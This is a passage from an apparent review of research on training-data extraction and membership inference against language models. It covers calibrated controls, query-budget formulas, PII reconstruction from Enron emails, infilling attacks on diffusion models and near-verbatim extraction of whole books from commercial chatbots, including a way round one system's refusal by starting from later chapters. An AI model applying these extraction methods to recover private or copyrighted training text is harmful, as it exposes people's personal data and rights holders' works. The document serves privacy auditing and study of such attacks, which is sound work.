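Cooper and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose developers publish its training data. They took 5,000 candidate passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 10 or 50 under greedy decoding.

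| Suffix length | Training passages completed | False-positive level set by the controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

The control figures are slightly higher than the raw completion rates because the calculation adds one to both counts, as in the p-value. The model completed 91 controls at 10 tokens and one at 50. The control completed at 50 tokens contained text from before the training cutoff.

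At 10 tokens, the false-positive level is about 24% of the completion rate for training passages. If the controls are comparable, predictability alone would account for about a quarter of the extractions that a study without controls would report. Every candidate was in the training data, so these completions are not false positives in the ordinary sense. The comparison also does not show which completions were due to predictability, and a passage can be both predictable and memorised.

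Greedy decoding gives every passage a score of 0 or 1, so there is no threshold to adjust. The researchers repeated the test using generation probabilities under top-k sampling (k = 40), with the false-positive rate set at 0.1%. The probability threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and about 0.000009 for 50-token suffixes. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the short suffixes and 2.64% of the long ones counted as memorised. Longer suffixes gave more evidence of memorisation, even though the model completed far fewer of them, because the controls rarely reached even a tiny probability.

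This approach is sensitive to bad controls. A manual check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. At the strictest level the test could certify, about 0.02%, the highest-scoring control alone sets the threshold. Removing those 12 controls raised the measured rate at that level from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### The calibrated rate is a membership advantage

Cooper and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the calibrated memorisation rate. For a threshold τ, it is

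M(τ) = Pr(score > τ | member) − Pr(score > τ | non-member)

This equals the advantage of a membership adversary that runs the extraction procedure on a passage and answers "member" if the score exceeds τ. Under greedy decoding, the advantage is the win rate minus the predictability, as in the direct reduction from extraction to membership inference. On the Wikipedia passages, the greedy extractor therefore has an estimated membership advantage of 5.7 percentage points for short suffixes and 0.7 for long ones.

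Cooper and colleagues describe their conformal test as a membership inference test. It compares many passages under one model, so it needs no reference models and takes much less compute than the likelihood ratio attack, which compares one passage across many models. However, it relies on the assumption that the passages are interchangeable.

On this view, every valid extraction claim is also a membership claim. This fits the idea that extraction and membership inference exploit the same leak, but it leaves out what matters most to people who treat extraction as a separate game. With suitable controls, the test would not support an extraction claim about the stock phrase or Jane Doe's email address, however often the model printed them. The test measures what the model retained from its training data, so it cannot show that an output is harmless.

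### Four books and their successors

A copyright holder usually wants to know about one particular book, not a population of passages. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books that were in its training data and paired each with a book the same author published after the training cutoff. For example, they compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets*, and Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

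They slid a 100-token window along each book and computed the probability of the second 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. Before setting a threshold, they removed passages in which the later book quoted older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. The threshold for each pair of books was the highest remaining suffix probability in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. A character of the older book's text counted as memorised if it fell within at least one suffix whose probability was above the threshold.

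| Book | Threshold | Share memorised | Share with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Not reported |

These thresholds are less extreme than they look. For a 50-token suffix, a probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to a geometric mean of about 38% per token, and 10⁻²⁷ to about 29%. No 50-token stretch of the later books' own prose had a probability above these thresholds.

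The book study has no certified false-positive rate. The windows overlap, so they aren't independent draws, and each threshold comes from the single highest score in one control book. Another book by the same author might have set a different threshold. The researchers also cleaned only the control books, which can only lower a threshold. They limited this risk by removing only passages whose earlier source they had found online, and a person checked each one. The results hold up reasonably well under a much higher threshold. *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, had only one window above its threshold, so the method does not flag every book the model trained on.

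### Memorised but out of reach

Most of the memorised text in *The Da Vinci Code* would never appear in practice. To have a 95% chance of sampling a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ queries. At a thousand queries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues calculate that an attacker with a budget of 100,000 queries per suffix could extract 12.3% of the book verbatim, or 18.7% if each suffix may differ from the original by up to five token edits.

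They therefore propose a new definition. For a given procedure, query budget and tolerance δ, a passage is extractably memorised if it meets two conditions:

1. Its score exceeds the threshold set by matched controls.
2. The procedure generates it within the query budget with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With a budget of 1,000 queries, the original alarm code meets both conditions. The stock phrase meets only the second, and a suffix from *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ meets only the first.

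The second condition also allows methods other than sampling, as long as they use about the same amount of compute. A search that used about as much compute as 20 samples per suffix recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, including 1.8% of the book that 100,000 samples would probably miss.

To apply this definition in the data extraction game, the challenger would have to cap the number of queries and run the adversary on controls. A single correct suffix would still win the game but would not by itself support a claim of memorisation.

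### Completing text that was not in the training data

Extraction may seem a poor sign of memorisation if models can complete passages they never trained on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), a different group from Liu, Evans and Xiong, tested whether they can in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete from the first. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of them. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

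Liu and colleagues then searched the training data for text resembling a random sample of the surviving passages, and found near-duplicates of every passage in the sample. When they instead deleted all text that shared any run of five tokens with a passage, only about 1% of the passages survived, and more of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, using 1,000 memorised passages. Many of the documents the model could complete were licences and other boilerplate. Exact deletion is least effective on such text, because another file may contain the same licence with a different year or name.

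Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training passage should count as a training passage. They define a non-member as a passage for which the training data contains nothing close enough to match. On that definition, much of the 40% is memorised text. The reply is convincing, and the best evidence for it comes from the search by Liu and colleagues.

But the disagreement is smaller than Cooper and colleagues suggest. They describe the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues as claiming that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. Liu and colleagues report a high overlap between membership and completion, and mainly criticise defining membership by shared runs of tokens. The complaint that they left near-duplicates in the data is fair for the exact-deletion experiment but much less so for the five-token filter. The 1% that survived that filter isn't a problem for the control-group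 view, because a model that can continue Roman numerals will also do so on unseen passages, and suitable controls would reveal this.

Another experiment in the same study raises an objection that is harder to answer. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent to be in a model's training data, such as a blog post, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. One method replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. Even a model with 500 million parameters could then complete one of the original texts word for word. Another method randomly changed the case of letters, which alters most of the tokens. The damaged copies can all be more than five token edits away from the original, so a membership definition with that tolerance would class the original as a non-member, even though the model had clearly learned it in training. Controls can show that a score is unusually high,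 but they can't determine what counts as having been in the training data.

### A random passage or a chosen one

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) raises a more general objection. In its example, a writer wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on her work. She has to show that the model would be unlikely to behave as it does if the company had left her work out. To measure this directly, she would have to retrain the model without her work, which she cannot do.

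Testing the model on other unseen texts does not solve the problem. Suppose that half of all training runs without her article would produce a model with a loss of 0 on it, and the other half a model with a loss of 1. Suppose also that every other unseen article always has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the other articles, so its measured false-positive rate would be zero, but it would wrongly flag her article half the time, leading to a false accusation against the company.

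The conformal guarantee is consistent with this example because it applies to a passage drawn at random in the same way as the controls, and such a draw would rarely pick the one odd article. But the writer did not draw her article at random. If she chose it because the model completes it unusually well, its score is no longer exchangeable with the control scores.

Zhang and colleagues propose guaranteeing the symmetry by design. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. If the model did not train on the article, the real number is equally likely to be any of the billion possible ones, so the chance that the model ranks it first is at most one in a billion. This is the same reasoning as in the conformal test, but the publisher's random choice creates the exchangeability that Cooper and colleagues have to assume. The method only works for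 text that someone prepared in advance.

Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of long passages as proof, because they assume that a model would almost never recite such a passage without having trained on it. The Wikipedia experiment supports this assumption, since greedy decoding completed none of the 4,988 clean controls at 50 tokens. But most of the 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* that counts as memorised is text that no attacker could realistically get the model to recite. The evidence that the model memorised this text is a comparison of probabilities, which is the kind of evidence that Zhang and colleagues reject as proof of training. The researchers didn't need such proof because they already knew that the book was in the training data, but a plaintiff trying to establish that fact would need it.

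### Whether later text is a fair comparison

Zhang and colleagues also object to taking non-members from after the training cutoff, because new text differs from old text in ways unrelated to membership. The Wikipedia and book experiments both use such non-members as controls.

Cooper and colleagues point out that controls can go wrong in two ways, with opposite effects. If they contain training text, they raise the threshold and hide memorisation. They can also be harder to predict than comparable older text, which lowers the threshold and may push the true false-positive rate above the certified one.

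The second problem is probably present to some extent, because the Wikipedia controls have the same weakness as the later articles in WikiMIA, and so do the book controls. The web had twenty years of reviews and plot summaries of *The Da Vinci Code* but none of *The Secret of Secrets*. Choosing a sequel with the same main character only partly makes up for this.

The 50-token Wikipedia result could hold even if the controls were much less predictable than the training passages. With no completions among 4,988 clean controls, the completion rate for text like the controls is unlikely to exceed about 0.06%. The model would have to complete unseen text from 2021 to 2023 more than ten times as often to account for the 0.74% on training passages. The 10-token result is more sensitive to such a mismatch. If the model would have completed 3% of unseen older passages, instead of 1.84%, the share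 of completions due to predictability would rise from 24% to 40%. The most direct check would be to delete the candidate passages and their near-duplicates, retrain the model and count how many it still completes. Liu and colleagues could do something similar with small models, but it would be very expensive for a model with 32 billion parameters.

Cooper and colleagues call their matching a best effort and say that the certified rate strictly describes only text like the controls. Some works have no close match. The Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, are almost certainly in the training data, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. A tester could use other unseen detective stories or general English prose instead, as long as the claim states this. But with such a loose comparison, a high score could partly reflect Doyle's style or the fame of his characters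 rather than memorisation of his sentences.

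## What the adversary may know and how often it may ask

With suitable controls, a tester can estimate how much of a win rate comes from memorisation, but the win rate also depends on what the adversary knows, what it must produce and how often it may query the model. The data extraction game gives the adversary a true prefix and requires the exact suffix, but sets no limit on queries. Hayes and colleagues found that repeated sampling could extract almost seven times as many passages from one model as a single greedy attempt.

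### A supplied prefix or a prompt the adversary finds

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) distinguishes two measures of memorisation. A passage is discoverably memorised if the model produces its suffix when prompted with its true prefix. It is extractably memorised if an adversary without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) describes the first kind as the target of an adversary who wants a particular text, and the second as the target of one who will accept any training text.

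The data extraction game formalises the targeted attack. A game for extractable memorisation would have no challenge passage. The adversary would query the model and output a string, and it would win if the string was in the training data. The game would need to set a minimum string length, because otherwise the adversary could win by outputting a common word such as "the".

Testing with true prefixes lets a tester calculate a success rate, such as the share of 10,000 randomly drawn training passages that the model completes. That share may overstate what an outsider can do, because someone who holds the first 50 tokens of a private email usually has a copy of the email already. The problem is smaller when an outsider could find or guess the prefix, as with a published novel or a secret that follows a stock phrase such as "The alarm code is".

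The same test can also understate the risk, because a model that does not produce a passage from its own prefix may produce it from another prompt. Chatbots are the clearest case. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the standard prefix test generally fails on them because they tend not to finish a user's sentences. A low score on a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model has not memorised the text.

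Counts of extractable text also understate memorisation, because they include only what the researchers' prompts brought out and the researchers could recognise. Nasr and colleagues did not have ChatGPT's training data, so, according to Ahmed and colleagues, they counted an output only if at least 50 tokens matched a substitute collection of text that the developers had probably used. This missed any memorised text from outside that collection. The attack still showed that an adversary can extract text without a prefix, since the prompts were unrelated to the text they recovered. The longest recovered string was over 4,000 characters.

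A low rate on one measure therefore does not imply a low rate on the other. A developer who holds the training data can use true prefixes to look for memorised passages, but the result does not show how many of those passages an adversary without that data would find.

### Personal details and the text around them

For personal data, the adversary's knowledge can vary more finely. Lukas and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, define three games with black-box access:

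- In the extraction game, the adversary has only the model and tries to produce personal details from its training data.
- In the reconstruction game, the adversary also has a document from which someone has removed one detail, and must restore it.
- In the inference game, the adversary has the redacted document and a list of candidates that includes the true one.

The baseline rises with the adversary's knowledge. A blind guess at a removed surname is rarely right, but a blind guess from a list of ten is right 10% of the time. An attack that picks the right name from that list 30% of the time has an advantage of only about 0.22 on the scale of Salem and colleagues, while the same success rate without a list would be much more alarming.

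An adversary with a redacted document, rather than just a prefix, can also read the text after the gap. To measure how much this helps, Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for five epochs on 10,000 Enron emails. Greedy decoding from the text before each email address recovered 35.9% of the addresses. They then used a method from Lukas and colleagues that samples several candidates from the preceding text, appends the following text to each and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest perplexity. With 16 candidates, recovery rose by 14 percentage points. The following text probably accounts for some of this gain, but the adversary also had 16 tries instead of one.

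The surrounding text can also let a model infer the answer. If an email quotes a colleague's address, the model can copy the company's format and fill in the recipient's name. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore removed prompts that contained any other email address before testing whether models could complete one.

### From one query to many

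Suppose that a single sample produces the correct suffix with probability g, and that the adversary may take n independent samples from the same prefix. One sample misses with probability 1 − g, so all n miss with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p. To find the number of queries needed, rewrite the condition as (1 − g)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p and take logarithms of both sides. Since log(1 − g) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

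n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − g)

The original alarm code had a generation probability of 0.02, so an adversary needs log(0.1) / log(0.98) queries, rounded up to 114, for a 90% chance of seeing it. A 50% chance takes 35 queries, and a 99% chance takes 228. The code first appears after 1/g = 50 queries on average, but an adversary who stops at 50 has only a 64% chance of having seen it.

The next table compares this code with two 50-token suffixes. In one, the model gives every true token a probability of 0.9. In the other, it gives 49 of the true tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.49, slightly less than it gives a wrong token.

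| Suffix | Generation probability | Greedy decoding | Queries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm code | 2% | Fails if another word ranks first | 114 |
| 50 tokens at 0.9 | About 0.5% | Succeeds | 446 |
| 49 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.49 | About 30% | Fails | 7 |

A tester who uses only greedy decoding would report the suffix that takes 446 samples as extractable and the one that takes seven as safe. An adversary who can choose the decoding method can extract both, the first with one greedy query and the second with several samples.

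The tester can calculate g from the token probabilities and apply the formula instead of running all these queries. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by generating 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones.

### How far greedy rates are off

Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were part of the Pythia models' training data. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the suffixes from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract at most 9.04%, because it never picked a token outside the top 40. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

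The greedy rate can also overstate how much text an adversary extracts. If a passage counts only when the adversary is 99.9% certain to see it, sampling from Pythia 2.8B needs about 170 queries per passage to match the greedy rate, and with fewer than ten it extracts almost nothing at that level of certainty. A user who tries a prompt a few times on a system that samples randomly may therefore see less training text than the developer measured with greedy decoding, while a persistent adversary sees more.

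The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of queries, at the same level of certainty. A developer who used greedy decoding to choose the safer model would have picked GPT-Neo, which is the wrong choice wherever users can sample.

With enough queries, some matches will occur by chance. Hayes and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 unseen emails from a spam classification dataset. Within 500,000 queries, 0.3% of the suffixes from these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron suffixes. This suggests that chance explains few of the Enron matches, although emails from a different source are only a loose control for Enron's, which contain the company's own stock phrases and signatures.

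Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, which presents a set of auditing tools from Meta, repeated the measurement with the same model, Pythia 12B, and 10,000 Enron emails. Their greedy rate was 4.5%, compared with the 3.07% that Hayes and colleagues found. They warn that the earlier work does not fully describe how it filtered the emails, so the two samples may differ. The general pattern recurred, so it is better supported than either exact rate. Under top-40 sampling, 1.4% of suffixes had a generation probability above 50%, but 6.8% had one above 1%, high enough for 230 queries or fewer to give a 90% chance of generating the suffix at least once.

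Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could use rate limits to keep the adversary from making enough queries to extract sensitive text. Commercial limits have been much looser. More and colleagues report that in September 2024 OpenAI's cheapest paid tier allowed 500 GPT-4 queries a minute, or 720,000 a day. That is enough for a 90% chance of generating a suffix at least once if its probability is about three in a million per query. But an adversary with 10,000 target prefixes would have only 72 queries a day for each.

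### Seeing the answer and choosing it

Under the (n, p) measure, an attempt succeeds if the correct suffix appears anywhere among the n samples. The data extraction game accepts only one answer, so an adversary who has sampled the correct suffix must still pick it out from the other samples, unless the game is changed to accept a list of guesses.

In the alarm code example, the model gives the true code, 4821, a probability of 0.002 and gives 1234 a probability of 0.05. The adversary needs 1,151 samples for a 90% chance of seeing 4821. On average, those samples contain 4821 about twice and 1234 about 58 times, so an adversary that submits the most frequent code loses. The suffix with a generation probability of 30% is much easier to recognise. Seven samples contain it about twice on average, so the adversary can identify it by its repetition if the wrong samples all differ from one another.

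An adversary that must choose one of its samples can win no more often than the correct suffix appears among them, and it reaches that limit only if it can always tell which sample is right. In the Delft team's entry in the GPT-Neo challenge, the correct suffix was among the candidates for 669 prefixes but had the lowest loss for only 498 of them. An attacker who can check the samples elsewhere gets closer to the limit.

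### When a near miss counts

Under an exact-match rule, a suffix with one wrong comma fails just like one that is entirely wrong. Melis and colleagues offer two looser rules. One accepts an output that contains the suffix anywhere, and the other accepts one that shares a long enough sequence of tokens with the suffix, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. On the Enron emails, greedy decoding from Pythia 12B succeeded on 4.5% of passages under the exact rule, 4.9% under the containment rule and 6.45% under the shared-sequence rule with a threshold of 0.8.

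The choice between exact and approximate matching matters more for long suffixes, because the model has more chances to make a small mistake. More and colleagues had Pythia generate 500 tokens instead of 50. Accepting outputs that were at least 95% similar by edit distance doubled the extraction rate. They found that edit distance became an unreliable sign of extraction at much lower thresholds.

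Hayes and colleagues add a tolerance to their definition. A passage is (ε, n, p)-discoverably extractable if, with probability at least p, one of n samples is within distance ε of the true suffix. This probability is much harder to calculate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has about 2.5 million variants that differ from it in exactly one token, and the model may give each a different probability. In practice, testers generate many samples and count how many fall within the tolerance. They must also apply the same tolerance to the controls, because a looser rule makes unseen text easier to match too.

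How much error to tolerate depends on how the extracted text will be used. A reader will hardly notice three changed words on a page of a novel, but a phone number with one wrong digit will reach the wrong person. The near miss can still help an attacker who knows that exactly one digit of a ten-digit number is wrong, because only 90 numbers are left to try.

### Several prompts and several models

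The data extraction game gives the adversary one model and one prefix. More and colleagues point out that real adversaries often have more than that. Developers release a model in several sizes and replace it with updated versions, many of them trained on much the same data. An adversary can also shorten a prefix or put other text in front of it, which requires no further knowledge of the passage.

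They therefore define a composite measure, which counts a passage as memorised if any model in a given set produces the suffix from any prompt in a given set. They tested it mainly on the Pythia models, which come in several sizes with checkpoints from throughout training. The main sample contained 100,000 sequences from early enough in the training data that every checkpoint they attacked had already been trained on them.

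The composite rate exceeds the best single rate because the attacks do not all succeed on the same passages. Longer prefixes extract more text overall, but some passages can be extracted only with a shorter prefix. Larger models memorise more, but More and colleagues cite a finding by Biderman and colleagues that up to 10% of what a smaller model memorises is not memorised by a larger one. Small changes to the prompt increased the amount of text extracted by over 20%. Combining checkpoints raised the rate to more than 1.5 times that of any single checkpoint.

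More and colleagues summarise the overall increase as up to twofold, but the multiple depends on the starting point. Their composite attack, which varied two factors together, such as prefix length and model size, had an extraction rate two to three times that of their basic setup and 1.5 to 2 times that of varying one factor alone. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered all the rates, but the composite attack on the deduplicated models still extracted about as much as the best single attack on the ordinary ones.

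The extraction rate rose similarly for personal data. The models were prompted with the text before each of 2,000 personal details in the training data, and an extraction counted as successful if the detail appeared within the next 100 tokens. The best single model produced 22.16% of the details. Combining model sizes raised this to 30.97%, and combining checkpoints raised it to 33.07%.

The results are good evidence that different attacks recover different text, but they do not show that switching models is the best way to use a query budget. An adversary who combines ten prefix lengths with eleven checkpoints sends 110 queries per passage. This attack should be compared with drawing 110 samples from one model, since results from Hayes and colleagues suggest that repeated sampling alone can greatly increase extraction. More queries also give predictable text more chances to match, so the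 controls should get the same number of attempts.

More and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they checked each output against the true text. A real adversary would have to make the extra queries and then work out which outputs were genuine. The extraction game would also need a different first step for this adversary, in which the challenger trains and releases a set of models.

### Whole books from commercial systems

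Ahmed and colleagues tested an adversary with much less information. They had black-box access to four commercial systems, saw only the generated text, and supplied only a short passage from the beginning of each book. The system had to generate the rest, using its own earlier output as context. This is harder than generating separate 50-token suffixes, where the tester supplies a fresh true prefix each time. A model that continued each stretch of text correctly with probability 99% would get through 100 stretches in a row only about 37% of the time.

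Exact matching is therefore of little use for a whole book. The researchers instead measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, nearly exact blocks and in the right order. They calculated it as follows:

1. They found the runs of words that the book and the output had in common.
2. They joined neighbouring runs separated by at most two words, and discarded any resulting block with fewer than 20 matching words.
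3. They joined the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, and discarded any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. They added up the matching words in the blocks that were left and divided the total by the length of the book.

If a system reproduces 60 words, gets one wrong and reproduces another 70, all 130 matching words count as one block. A run of 60 correct words surrounded by invented text does not count. The measure also misses passages that appear out of order, so it probably understates how much text the systems reproduced.

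The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, including the two already mentioned.

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of three other books: *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States, and *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are not. Some of the safeguards against this kind of output failed. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of the Harry Potter book, so its 4.0% mainly reflects where it stopped. The researchers found other memorised text when they started from later chapters. A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since 4.0% of this book is about 3,200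 words.

The figures don't rank the four systems by risk, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each and mostly report the run that recovered the most text. The figures show that extraction on this scale was possible in August and September 2025, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it. Providers also change their systems, and the extraction procedure still worked on some of the four when the researchers checked in December 2025.

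The researchers did not have the training data, so each result also involves a claim about membership. They argue that a system given only a book's opening is extremely unlikely to produce 100 or more nearly exact words of the book unless its developers trained it on that text. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data of all four systems ended. None of the systems got past the first step, continuing the opening. One control book is limited evidence, but the length of the matches, some of them thousands of words, also supports the claim.

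### Models that fill gaps in any order

Splitting a passage into a prefix and a suffix suits a model that writes from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a text in which some or all of the tokens are masked, and fills them in over several steps, in an order that need not run from left to right. It can use the text on both sides of a gap, so the text it is given need not be the beginning of the passage.

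Luo and colleagues extend the (n, p) definition to this case by replacing the prefix with a mask. A passage is extractable under a given mask if the model, shown the unmasked tokens, restores all the masked ones within n attempts with probability at least p. The usual test is the special case in which the mask covers the end of the passage. The reconstruction game for personal data corresponds to a mask over a name or number in the middle.

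The number of steps now matters too, because the model predicts tokens independently when it fills them in during the same step. Suppose two masked tokens each have a probability of 0.5 given the visible text, and once one is correctly in place, the probability of the other rises to 0.95. The model gets both right with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it fills them at once, and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 if it fills them one after the other.

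Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Filling in tokens in the same order but in finer steps never lowers the chance of an exact match, provided that additional correct context never makes the remaining tokens less likely. They conclude that left-to-right generation, which adds one token at a time, behaves like an upper limit on that chance. The theorem does not fully support this conclusion, because it compares step sizes within one model, not two models with different training.

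To test that comparison separately, they trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. They then fine-tuned both for one epoch on the Enron emails and prompted them with the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses. With 10,000 queries, the left-to-right model had at least an even chance of producing each of 213 addresses. The diffusion model reached that level for only 16, even when it filled in one token per step. A larger diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, reached it for 179 addresses when it filled in one token per step and for nine when it filled all the gaps at once.

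These results suggest that diffusion models leak less, but the test gave both kinds of model only a prefix. Wang and Asokan argue that this withholds the information a diffusion model is best able to use. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on 10,000 texts and revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token passage. The model restored 0.18% of the passages exactly when the first 50 tokens were visible, and 0.41% when 25 tokens were visible at each end. Both rates are low, but the adversary had the same amount of text each time, so the difference comes from the position of the visible text.

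The effect was much larger for redacted emails. After fine-tuning on the Enron messages, LLaDA restored 16.3% of email addresses when given only the preceding text and 40.5% when also given the text that followed. Llama 2 recovered 35.9% with greedy decoding, but it still did better than LLaDA when it sampled candidates and ranked them using the following text. Luo's team therefore agrees with Wang and Asokan about attacks that use only a prefix, but they disagree about whether such attacks are a fair basis for comparing the two kinds of model.

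A mask can also cover the beginning of a text. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of user prompts and responses, then gave it responses with the prompts masked. It restored the exact prompt in 3.36% of cases. A left-to-right model can't fill in an earlier gap directly, although an adversary could use it to score candidate prompts by how well the response follows from them. All these results come from models that the researchers fine-tuned for five epochs on small datasets, because the diffusion models' original training data is not public. The results are therefore better evidence about which masks help an adversary than about how much a released model leaks.

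How much hidden text a model can restore without having memorised it depends on which tokens are masked. When Wang and Asokan hid 50 tokens at random positions, LLaDA restored 56% of the hidden tokens but only 0.37% of the complete passages. Many of the individual tokens would have been easy to guess from their neighbours. The redacted email addresses allow a more useful comparison, because Wang and Asokan also tested LLaDA on them before fine-tuning. Given the same surrounding text, it restored 1.4% of the addresses, so nearly all of the 40.5% restored after fine-tuning came from training on the emails.

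## Whether the two attacks succeed on the same text

If extraction and membership inference exploit the same leak, a passage that is easy to extract should also be easy to identify as training text, though the reverse need not be true. Testing this well requires a strong membership attack, a model whose training data is known, and enough extractable text to compare. Each of the main experiments lacks one of these.

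### Reference models at scale

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the likelihood ratio attack on language models, even though it requires a lot of computation. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with the GPT-2 design, ranging from 10 million to about one billion parameters. The largest training sets had 50 million passages of web text, about a hundred times the number of sentences in the 2021 test of the same attack.

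To attack a model trained on N passages, they started with a fixed pool of 2N passages and trained every model on a different random half. Each passage was therefore in the training data of about half the reference models, so they could use the same set of models for every passage.

The researchers mainly report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On a model with 140 million parameters, increasing the number of reference models from one to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, and increasing it from eight to 64 added another 7.6%. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so they used 128 for the other attacks.

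Hayes and colleagues trained the target models realistically, with a single pass over the data and about 20 training tokens per parameter. The attack always beat guessing, but its AUC peaked at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. The larger models also had more training data, so this doesn't mean that larger models are safer. When every model was trained on the same 8.3 million passages, the attack identified more members in the larger models.

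Repetition clearly made membership inference more successful. The attack's AUC against a model with 44 million parameters was 0.620 after one pass over the full training set, and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. The fine-tuning experiments on code models showed that repeated passages are also much easier to extract. A change to the training setup can therefore raise both risks, even if they affect different passages within one model.

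### Extracting the highest-scoring passages

To compare the attacks passage by passage, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages with the highest membership scores under the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability of the next 50.

The most likely suffix, which came from a member, had a probability of about 0.0067, so an adversary would need 343 samples for a 90% chance of seeing it. Most of the others, from members and non-members alike, had probabilities below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, far too low for any sampling attack to extract. The researchers observed no correlation between membership scores and extraction, and suggest that the two attacks pick up different signals of memorisation.

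The result is good evidence that a high membership score does not make a passage extractable. It is much weaker evidence that the two risks are unrelated, because almost nothing in the sample was extractable. If an attacker can extract only one passage in a thousand, the data can't show which kinds of passages tend to be extractable. The sample also contained only high-scoring passages, which excluded any that were easy to extract but had ordinary membership scores, so the test can't measure how well the membership attack identifies extractable text.

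The membership scores were also noisy. Even among the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, members were only about two and a half times as common as non-members. Such noise makes any real correlation look weaker.

The length of the suffix explains part of the gap between the attacks. A probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for 50 tokens corresponds to a geometric mean of about 13.5% per token. At that rate, a ten-token suffix would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A shorter suffix would therefore have made more passages extractable, but probably not the typical one. The two measurements also covered different tokens. The membership attack used the loss on the whole passage and tended to work better on longer passages, whereas the extraction test used only tokens 51 to 100. The membership attack could therefore detect a long passage's membership from tokens outside that range.

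More basically, the membership score is relative while the generation probability is absolute, as in the example of the alarm code that remained less probable than 1234. The two rankings would therefore probably differ somewhat even if both attacks worked perfectly.

### Membership scores inside an extraction attack

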